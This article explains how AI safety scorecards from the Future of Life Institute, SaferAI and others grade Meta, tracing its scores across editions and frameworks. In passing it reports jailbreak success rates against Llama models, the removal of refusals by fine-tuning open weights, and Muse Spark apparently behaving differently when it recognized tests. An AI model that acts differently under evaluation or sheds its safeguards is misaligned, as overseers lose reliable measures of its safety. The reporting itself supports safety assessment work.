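# How AI safety scorecards grade Meta, and whether they penalize open release

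## Who grades AI companies on safety, and how?

AI safety scorecards are published assessments that give AI companies comparable grades or percentages for how they handle the risks of their models. Nonprofits and university groups produce them, mostly from public documents, and companies can choose whether to cooperate. The best known are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the ratings from the research organization SaferAI. Meta has done poorly on most of them. For years it let anyone download its best models, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether this open release explains any of Meta's low grades depends on each scorecard's criteria, which vary considerably.

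### Weights, safeguards and safety frameworks

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers. If the developer makes the weights available for download, the model is open-weight. The term is narrower than "open source" because the training data and code may stay secret, though companies and reporters often use the two interchangeably. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

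Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It takes far less computing power than the original training, and anyone with the weights and some skill can do it. This affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as refusing to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Others are separate filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. A person who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filters and try to fine-tune the refusals away. The developer of a closed model keeps control of both kinds of safeguard, and can watch for misuse and tighten them after release.

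A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sets thresholds for them, and describes what the company will do if a model crosses one. Twelve companies, including Meta, published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

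### Four ways of grading

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. For the fourth edition (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. The evidence came from companies' own documents, press investigations, test results and answers to a 35-question survey, which Meta and four other companies returned. Staff sorted it under 37 indicators, such as watermarking or bug bounties, and grouped the indicators into six domains. Seven academics and governance experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

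Each letter grade has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. It seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. Because each domain makes up a sixth of the total, improving by a full letter in one domain raises a company's overall score by about 0.17, roughly half the distance from a D to a D+. Outsiders can't work out how much a single indicator contributes, because each reviewer decides how heavily to weigh the items in a domain and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

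Reading so widely lets a panel consider things that no company would put in a policy, such as lawsuits or the treatment of employees who speak up. But the panel has no inside access to companies, and the Institute concedes that it has to take official reports as truthful. It also cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Some indicators are also only loosely related to safety practice. A company could test its models carefully without answering the Institute's survey or endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, but both are indicators under Information Sharing.

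SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, grades one document per company, its safety framework, against 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues drew these from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately with important gaps, and 100% only if the treatment is exemplary. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria carry different weights, but their four dimensions (identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance) count equally. Anthropic has the highest score of the twelve companies, 34%, which is the average of its 26, 21, 41 and 49% on the four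 dimensions.

These percentages are not school marks. SaferAI chose a benchmark that it calls aspirational, and a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would still reach only 51%. What the method offers is a trail: for each of the 780 scores SaferAI published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that a company or a critic can dispute a particular judgment. (One reason to want such a trail is that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The paper discloses this.)

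But the checklist covers only what the written policy says. A company with good internal practice and a thin policy will score badly, and one that breaks its promises may score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria also don't test whether a commitment is any good. A company gets credit for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

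Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models counts disclosures instead. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), it scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which run from how a developer builds its model to how people use it afterwards. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, finds that companies reveal least about training data and computing power. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index, since the researchers added indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. The larger limitation is that the index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that fully described a careless testing program could score higher than a careful developer that kept quiet.

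The remaining approach is to test the models. Researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or questions meant to elicit lies, and score the answers. The score depends on how the model behaves, so a company can't raise it just by writing better policies. The Future of Life Institute doesn't run such tests for its scorecard, but it gives its panel results from several: two from Stanford (HELM Safety and AIR-Bench), one called TrustLLM, and a set from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

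Even so, a good test result is limited evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute advises treating benchmark performance as a floor, because standard tests leave out harms such as self-harm after conversations with a chatbot. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found an effect on behavior, apparently from test recognition, in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. For an open-weight model, the result also describes only the copy that the developer released, and somebody else may be running a copy with the refusals trained out.

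### Why the two main verdicts are not independent

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, whose four items are SaferAI's four dimensions under nearly the same names. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings, which the Institute used in preparing the file for its reviewers, but the two organizations did their scoring separately.

If both organizations fault Meta's framework, their criticisms are therefore not two independent findings. The Institute's reviewers start from SaferAI's list and much of the same evidence, so if the list leaves out something Meta does well, or SaferAI's staff misread a passage, the reviewers are likely to repeat the error.

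The overlap affects only one of the six domains, and the other five rest largely on material that SaferAI's checklist doesn't cover. The shared categories also haven't produced the same ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind overall, whereas the Institute's panel in 2026 gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Both companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. But Stelling and colleagues had already noticed a similar disagreement with an earlier edition of the Institute's scorecard. They attributed it to their focus on explicit commitments, because Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary wording.

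### Meta's models since 2024

Graders usually examine a company's flagship, meaning its most capable released model. Meta's flagships were open-weight until 2025 and have been closed since April 2026, but the company still releases weights.

| Date | Model | Weights | Place in Meta's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open | Flagship |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open | Flagship |
| April 8, 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Flagship |
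| August 10, 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Small model |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Flagship |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Below the flagship |

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta's reorganized AI laboratories. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Meta's switch to a closed model worried developers who had built projects on Llama. Access was narrow even for a closed model. Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could use the model, through a private preview of the API, and Fortune (2026) judged it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions.

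It began to do so four months later. Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive license on the day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay against concentrated control of AI (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Associated Press, 2026). Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer. It has 30 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size and roughly the number of its weights (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Meta also promised to open the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

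The larger release took about nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Anyone may download the weights, under a license with some commercial restrictions, and Meta points developers to tools for fine-tuning them. Meta gave this version additional safety training because, it said, open weights raise considerations of their own. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced a stronger pair of models, which the company offers through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. So Meta now keeps its best model closed and publishes the weights of less capable ones.

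The editions' dates affect any comparison of grades. The Future of Life Institute published its first edition in late 2024, when Llama 3.1 was Meta's flagship, and two more in July and December 2025, after Llama 4. Its 2026 reviewers used evidence up to June 3, eight weeks after the launch of Muse Spark and two months before Muse Glimmer. They therefore graded Meta during the one short period when its newest model was closed and it had not yet resumed open releases. The Llama weights were still in circulation even then, because a company cannot recall files that others have already copied.

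## Why has the Future of Life Institute graded Meta between F and D+?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have given Meta an F, two Ds and a D+. In all four editions of its scorecard, they have failed Meta on existential safety, meaning its preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and given it no more than a C- in any other domain. In 2025 they complained mostly about missing information, as Meta published very little about how it tested its models for dangerous capabilities and didn't return the Institute's survey. In 2026 Meta published a long safety report and returned the survey, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32.

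### From evidence to a grade

The Institute's staff begin with a grading sheet for each domain. Each sheet defines the indicators, briefly explains why each is included, and lists evidence for each company with links to the sources. Staff prefer companies' own documents, and use journalism for practices that companies haven't disclosed. The survey covers topics that companies seldom publish much about, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release, and internal use of new models.

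Reviewers receive the sheets and the survey answers together. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), they had from June 24 to July 9 to consider 33 indicators for seven companies. They could add a short comment to each grade.

Each sheet ends by defining the letter grades. For Risk Assessment in that edition, a C meant moderate confidence that the company would detect dangerous capabilities, with concerning gaps. A D meant low confidence, and an F meant the company had no credible basis for detecting them. The standard is absolute, so every company could fail. One reviewer said they emphasized risk treatment and governance when grading safety frameworks, because understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it.

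The Future of Life Institute then averages the scores, first across reviewers and then across domains. In July 2025 it published a number beside each domain's letter grade, so anyone can repeat the second step. Meta scored 1.0 for Risk Assessment, 1.65 for Current Harms, 1.5 for Safety Frameworks, 0.33 for Existential Safety, 0.85 for Governance and Accountability, and 1.0 for Information Sharing. The average of these six scores is 1.06, a D.

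### Meta's results in four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in December 2024. The later results in this table come from its July 2025 edition, its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | F | D | D | D+ |
| Score | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
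| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk Assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | F | D | D- | D+ |

Meta's score rose most between the first two editions, by 0.41 points. Up to 0.25 of that came from Safety Frameworks, and most of the rest came from Information Sharing. The 2026 gain of 0.22 was spread across more domains. Based on the point values of the letter grades, Information Sharing contributed about 0.10 and Safety Frameworks about 0.07, with smaller gains in Risk Assessment and Governance. Meta's grade fell only in Current Harms.

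Meta's rank is a poor guide to its progress. In December 2025, Meta missed fifth place by 0.02 points. The scores of the companies just above it then fell so far that Meta would have come fourth in July 2026 even if its own score hadn't changed.

### Thin evidence in the first two editions

Meta had not published a safety framework by December 2024, so the first panel had nothing to grade in that domain. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in 2025. The July panel praised the framework's provisions for ongoing monitoring and for threat modeling (working out step by step how somebody could use a model to cause harm). It criticized every company's framework, including Meta's, for covering few risks and for not specifying conditions for a pause that outsiders could verify.

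Meta published little documentation for Llama 4 Maverick, the model the Future of Life Institute reviewed in July 2025. The institute counted about 14 pages in the model card, one of them on severe risks. Meta reported testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but gave no results and named no tests. The institute's staff found nothing on whether the model could speed up AI research or might scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

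Meta also did not explain how hard its testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. This matters because a model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools or repeated tries. Staff found no report of independent testing before the model's release.

Ordinary safety benchmarks don't explain Meta's D+ in Current Harms. On Stanford's HELM Safety tests, which include harmful requests and questions that probe for social bias, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.91 out of 1, in the middle of the six models with results. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Maverick scored 0.69, fourth of six. Its 0.60 on TrustLLM was the lowest of seven, but the highest was only 0.64.

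Meta's models did worse when people tried to defeat their safeguards. In a contest run with the UK AI Security Institute, attempts to manipulate Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 1.5 to 4.1% for the three other models listed. The panel also saw a Cisco study of the older Llama 3.1, in which automated attacks got past the safeguards on 96% of 50 harmful prompts. Reviewers criticized Meta for releasing weights that others could fine-tune, but gave it some credit for the privacy people gain by running a model on their own machines.

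For Existential Safety, the Future of Life Institute listed the framework and a 2024 essay by Zuckerberg as Meta's strategy. In the essay, Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer, partly because many people can inspect them and partly because large institutions can keep smaller bad actors in check. Staff found no plan for controlling a model that might work against its developer, and no grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers. They credited Meta with six publications on extreme risks since 2024, compared with 20 from Anthropic. On the panel's scale, an F means that a strategy is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe or makes one more likely. Meta averaged 0.33 rather than zero, so at least one reviewer must have graded it above an F.

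Meta lost points under Governance for political lobbying, which reviewers gave significant weight. It had lobbied for looser rules in the EU's AI Act and against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and trade groups with ties to Meta had opposed a similar bill in New York. Reviewers also cited past retaliation against employees who had raised concerns. Under Information Sharing, Meta lost points because its leaders publicly played down extreme risks and because it had not submitted a report on its risk management to a voluntary G7 process.

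### A new edition with almost the same score

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute cited the framework as Meta's main progress. It called the document relatively comprehensive and the only one with outcome-based thresholds, but objected that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and left it unclear who makes decisions. The July panel had already graded a version of the same framework, which helps explain why the grade for Safety Frameworks stayed at D+.

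Meta's Governance grade rose from D- to D, while its Information Sharing grade fell from D to D-. Between the editions, the Institute moved its lobbying indicator from Governance to Information Sharing. This may explain part of both changes, so the higher Governance grade may not reflect any change in how Meta was governed. The Institute also added items to Information Sharing, including whether a company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta had not.

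The Institute advised Meta to test more thoroughly, explain its methods and give internal oversight bodies real authority. It also asked for a culture that takes severe risks more seriously, "including a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights." It again asked Meta to complete the survey, which five of the eight companies had returned.

### What improved in 2026, and what didn't

The fourth panel had far more evidence about Muse Spark than earlier panels had about Llama 4. Meta reported that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta couldn't rule out that it would substantially help an attacker. Meta judged this risk to be moderate or lower with safeguards. It rated the cyber risk as moderate, and the risk of losing control of the model as moderate or lower.

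Meta also documented its testing methods better. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta tested a version of the model without trained refusals, gave it software tools, and allowed up to 30 attempts on some hacking challenges. Outside organizations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, took part in testing before Meta deployed the model widely inside the company. But Meta didn't say whether those testers were financially independent of it or free to publish their findings.

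The panel raised Risk Assessment only from D to D+, which seems severe by its own scale. In 2026 a D meant fragmented assessments with weak methods and no external review, while a C allowed for partial assessments with a little outside input. The evidence on Muse Spark looks closer to the C description. The only gap specific to Meta in the published summary is the lack of tests for manipulation. Meta had also run no human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without a model's help, but the panel found none for any of the nine flagship models.

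One of Meta's listed improvements is doubtful. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with offering bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. But in the evidence for the same edition, the institute's staff described a program limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, and noted that Meta hadn't updated it since Muse Spark's release. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong or incomplete.

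Meta received its best grade, a C-, in Safety Frameworks. Reviewers again praised its threat modeling but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also complained that Meta had narrowed the range of risks it covers, had not disclosed thresholds and had given its board no power over deployment decisions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta had weakened an earlier commitment to pause if it could not manage a risk.

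At least two things could explain why Meta's Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmark collections, so reviewers had less to set against Meta's record of incidents. The Institute had also just added an indicator for that record. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury verdict. The panel also noted incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. The indicator is meant to cover harms involving a company's AI products, but the reviewer didn't connect the verdict to any AI model in the published comment. If the verdict concerned Meta's other products, it is better evidence of the company's general conduct than of Muse Spark's safety.

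Meta's governance grade rose to D+, partly because reviewers found its whistleblowing arrangements reasonable as written. They doubted that the arrangements worked in practice, because Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize the company. Employees who have seen Meta do this may not trust even a well-designed hotline.

Meta's Information Sharing grade rose two steps to D+. Meta had returned the survey, and reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership. It still did not publish the standing instructions it gives its models or a description of how they should behave. Its Existential Safety grade remained an F. Reviewers welcomed Meta's new attention to loss of control, but judged the industry's efforts in this area, including Meta's, entirely inadequate.

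Meta kept Muse Spark's weights closed, but none of the published comments on its 2026 grades gives this as a reason for improvement. The domain in which Meta did worse includes an indicator on weight release.

### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it gave Meta a D for Risk Assessment in July 2025. Meta may have tested Llama 4 carefully and kept the results to itself, or it may have done little testing. The low grade is defensible either way, since outsiders can't rely on tests they haven't seen, but it may understate what Meta did. Similarly, some of the improvement in 2026 could reflect fuller reporting rather than better testing.

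The survey adds to this effect. Returning it is an indicator under Information Sharing, and the answers can also serve as evidence in other domains, as Meta's did on whistleblowing. Rewarding companies for answering is a reasonable way to encourage openness, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of safety.

The panel had six members in July 2025, eight in December and seven in July 2026, and not all of them graded every domain. In July 2025, some of Meta's domain scores may have come from only two or three reviewers. Its 0.85 for Governance is the average of a D and a D-, and its 0.33 for Existential Safety is the average of one D and two Fs. This is only a guess, because larger groups could produce the same scores and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

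The rise in Meta's overall score from 1.06 to 1.10 during 2025 means very little. If only two people graded a domain, one of them could move the overall score by 0.08, twice that rise, by changing a D to a C. The rise to 1.32 is harder to dismiss because four domains improved at once, but the comparison is still imperfect because two reviewers had left, one had joined, and the Institute had added two indicators. The Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent. It also warns that a method based on documents may undervalue safety culture.

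A different worry is that the Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. It organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and the 2025 superintelligence statement, which is now one of its indicators. Outside experts assign the grades, and the Institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But its staff choose the indicators and assemble the evidence, and some of the experts are advocates too. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A reviewer who thought SB 1047 was a bad bill would presumably not have marked Meta down for opposing it.

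Removing Existential Safety from Meta's average tests part of this objection. That domain depends most on the Institute's view of where AI is heading, because a company that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to write a plan for controlling it. Without it, Meta's average would rise from 1.06 to 1.20 for July 2025, still a D, and from 1.32 to at most 1.58 for July 2026, still a D+. So Meta's low grades in those editions don't depend on accepting the Institute's views about superintelligence, although those views may influence other domains in ways that are harder to separate.

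The Institute describes the Index as biannual, and its previous winter edition came out in December. A winter 2026 edition would be the first that could cover Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. It would therefore be the first to grade Meta while the company keeps its flagship closed and releases the weights of other new models.

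## Why does SaferAI rate Meta's risk management as weak?

SaferAI has rated Meta three times since October 2024, at 14%, 22% and 21%. Other companies did little better, and Meta came fourth of twelve in the latest round. In the last two rounds Meta outscored every other company on explaining how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It lost points because its safety framework had little on how Meta would secure its models, and nothing on a board committee or internal audit that could check its decisions.

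### From the text of a framework to a percentage

SaferAI divides its 65 criteria into four parts. Risk identification covers whether a company lists known dangers, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers whether the company states how much risk it will accept and sets paired thresholds, which require protections of a certain strength once a model reaches a certain level of danger. Risk treatment covers the protections, such as security around the weights, and whether the company keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

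Each part makes up a quarter of the total score, but the criteria within a part have very different weights. A policy of halting development when protections fall short is worth 13% of its part, or 3.25% of the total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, which lists five companies' scores on SaferAI's criteria. Having an executive risk officer is worth only 0.85% of the total, according to the weights in the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025).

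The scorers choose from seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. For the twelve-company study, one researcher drafted the scores for the first three parts, another drafted those for governance, and two more checked them for consistency. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always clear. On the halting criterion, the difference between those two scores would change a company's total by 0.8 points, most of the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

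SaferAI bases its ratings only on companies' frameworks. In its first round it also counted model cards and research papers, but it later decided that these show what a company did on one occasion, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. Counting them also favors companies that publish a lot. A Google DeepMind spokesperson objected to TIME in July 2025 that reports like SaferAI's leave out some of the company's safety work. This is true, and Meta could object for the same reason. SaferAI replies that its criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly, because outsiders can't hold it to promises they haven't seen.

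### Meta's first framework

Meta had no framework in October 2024, when SaferAI published its first ratings. SaferAI graded six companies on how they tried to find flaws in their models, anticipated threats and reduced risks. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that SaferAI rated Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak". Only xAI did worse, with 0 out of 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate".

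Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this was about a week before the deadline for companies that had promised one at the Seoul summit. The post also criticizes Meta for giving no details of its risk assessments. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* applies only to future models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

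The framework covered two areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta named six catastrophic outcomes in these areas, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, or widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. It then described scenarios that could lead to each outcome and the abilities a model would need. Meta also promised to hold periodic workshops to look for new threats, and to test for any they found.

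Meta's strongest commitment applied to models at its "critical" threshold. Meta would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk, and meanwhile would limit access to a small number of experts. But a model reached this threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. A model that made an attack much easier might not qualify if attackers could already carry it out by other means, including with a competitor's model. The threshold could therefore become harder to reach as other companies released more capable models.

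Below that threshold, Meta promised to bring risks down to "moderate levels". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for this standard because it hadn't defined "moderate".

### Where the 22% came from

SaferAI released its second ratings on July 17, 2025. This time it reviewed the companies' frameworks (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Meta scored 22%, behind Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) but ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). SaferAI rated none of the five better than "weak". TIME put Meta's previous score at 14%, but the two scores are hard to compare because SaferAI had made its method more detailed and was now grading a document that hadn't existed the first time.

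The total conceals large differences between the parts. This table sets Meta's scores beside those from the later study of twelve companies.

| Part | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, twelve-company study | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 33% | 23% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 36% | 27% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | about 4% (inferred) | 20% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 15% | 20% |
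| Total | 22% | 21% | 18% |

Meta led the five companies on the first two parts in July 2025. About 28 of its 33 points for risk identification came from threat modeling. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* gives Meta 90% for publishing threat models for every area of risk it covers, and gives no other company more than 75%. Meta has 0% for searching for unknown dangers, as does every other company except OpenAI, which has 3%.

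Meta scored 36 points for risk analysis. About 12 of them came from its promise to halt development, on which it scored 90%, and another 8 came from describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent. The promise to halt also explains how Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which scored 10% on that criterion. That difference accounted for 2.6 points in the total score, more than Meta's 2-point lead.

Meta lost 85 of the 100 points for governance. It did well on one criterion, scoring 75% for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. It scored 0% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, 0% for any other governing body with that role, 0% for internal audit and 10% for external auditors. Each of these four criteria is worth 10 points, so together they account for 39 of the points lost. Meta also scored 0% for an executive risk officer, a central team that manages risk, and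 a culture in which employees can speak up.

Meta's other scores imply that it scored about 4% on risk treatment. Its 22% total is the average of four equally weighted parts, so the parts must add up to about 88, and the three known scores add up to 84. Because the scores are rounded, the actual figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.5%.

This assumes that the sheets and the published totals belong to the same assessment. The assumption looks reasonable because the same subtraction gives 38% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, close to their later SaferAI scores of 41% and 38%. Meta's 4% deserves less confidence than the other figures because it is much further from the company's later score of 20%.

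### Almost the same total, with different parts

In the twelve-company study, which SaferAI revised in March 2026, totals ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Meta's 21% was above the median of 18%. (The tables give Meta 27% for risk analysis, just behind OpenAI, but a passage in the text has Meta in first place with 30%. The total fits the lower figure.)

Meta's total fell by only a point, but SaferAI gave much lower scores to what had been Meta's best sections. The score for threat modeling dropped from 69 to 41%, which accounts for the whole fall in risk identification. SaferAI cut the score for Meta's promise to halt development from 90 to 50%, because the promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The score for showing that Meta's pairs of thresholds would keep risk tolerable fell from 50 to 25%. Using the July weights, these last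 two changes account for about 8 of the 9 points that Meta lost in risk analysis.

Stricter scoring seems a likelier explanation than a weaker policy for the ten-point fall in one part of Meta's rating. Meta did issue version 1.1 of its framework on July 14, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025). SaferAI's ratings came out three days later, so the July scores may describe the earlier text. But Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks during the analysis, and they rechecked every company's scores for consistency when one of them published a revision.

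The apparent rise in risk treatment offset most of these losses. Meta's best scores there were for continuing to look for danger after release. It got 75% for its plan to design new tests when experts identify a new threat, and 50% for the workshops meant to find such threats. No other company did as well on either criterion. Meta also got 50% for saying it would watch how deployed models behave to judge whether its protections were adequate.

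Meta scored poorly on its protections. It received 75% for stating how secure a dangerous model should be, but 10% for describing the measures that would make it that secure. Amazon, which spent nearly three pages describing such measures and named its encryption standards, received 74% for its description. Meta also listed safeguards against misuse without explaining which it would apply at each level of danger.

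Meta committed to stress-testing safeguards only for models that were "not being considered for external release", according to Stelling and colleagues. This omission is particularly relevant to Meta's business because it leaves out the models the public would use. Some of Meta's omissions may reflect how hard it is to promise lasting protections for a model that anyone can download, but the missing security measures concern models that Meta still holds.

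### Does a young field excuse the low scores?

SaferAI warns that low scores "may be natural given the nascency of AI risk management". The aviation and nuclear power industries had decades to develop their practices, often by learning from accidents. Nobody yet has an established way to calculate the probability that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. In the twelve-company study, SaferAI gave no company more than 10% for expressing its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

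The caveat doesn't help Meta much, because Meta is above the median in the parts where methods are least developed. Its low scores are mostly for things that other industries already know how to do. Meta scored 15% for governance, five points below the median. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies could borrow such arrangements, along with much of cybersecurity.

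A better defense is that a zero may only mean that the framework didn't mention a practice. Meta is a large public company, and it may have had channels for complaints and internal reviews in 2025 that it left out of the document. The score is therefore better evidence of what Meta had promised to do than of how it handled risk.

Rankings against smaller companies also require some caution. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five SaferAI counts as leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

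### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced the framework with the longer and more specific *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark. The SaferAI scores above do not cover the new framework.

It adds loss of control to the two earlier areas of risk. Meta is concerned about no longer being able to evaluate models reliably before deployment, perhaps because they behave differently in tests, or to monitor them in use. Meta also promises to publish a safety report with each major release, open or closed, and to update the report if a closed model becomes open. It will assume that attackers can retrain any model whose weights it plans to release.

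The most disputed revision concerns the pause in development. Meta now labels its response to a critical model "Develop with Mitigations". It will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" or, according to a later passage, only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Read literally, this still requires Meta to stop if it can't meet the condition, and Meta describes the security a critical model needs as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". But the label no longer includes the instruction to stop, and Meta will decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

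The trigger, however, is now broader. A model also counts as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios, even if it isn't uniquely capable of doing so. This partly fixes the weakness that had lowered Meta's score. But the old uniqueness test still applies to deployment, and Meta promises tighter control of a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

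Meta has also introduced numerical thresholds. If a model reaches a 75% success rate in any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, Meta will provisionally treat it as high risk and won't deploy it until Meta has run harder tests. For biological weapons, Meta gives an illustrative standard based on a test called BioTIER. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods to get around its safeguards.

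SaferAI had given no company more than 10% for measurable standards of this kind, so Meta could gain points here. The second figure would allow unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests made under attack, while SaferAI's own example of a measurable standard was an attack success rate below 1%. But SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is strict, so a lax one could still raise Meta's score.

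Meta has also narrowed some of its old governance gaps. A Director of Alignment and Risk now carries out risk assessments under the Chief AI Officer, and Meta is developing a protocol that will let employees report violations anonymously and protect them from retaliation. Meta still leaves itself a good deal of discretion, for example by bringing in outside experts "where appropriate". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that the leading companies' updated frameworks, including Meta's, "have weak teeth".

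A rough calculation suggests that the revisions would not change Meta's rating much. If SaferAI gave the new director 75% and the reporting protocol 90%, as it did for Anthropic's equivalents, Meta's total would rise by about 1.4 points on the July 2025 weights. If SaferAI also withdrew all credit for the promise to halt development, which would be harsh given the text, Meta would lose 1.6 points. A board committee that oversaw risk decisions could by itself add up to 2.5 points, but Meta leaves approval of new models to the Chief AI Officer and the director.

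## How does Meta fare on other scorecards?

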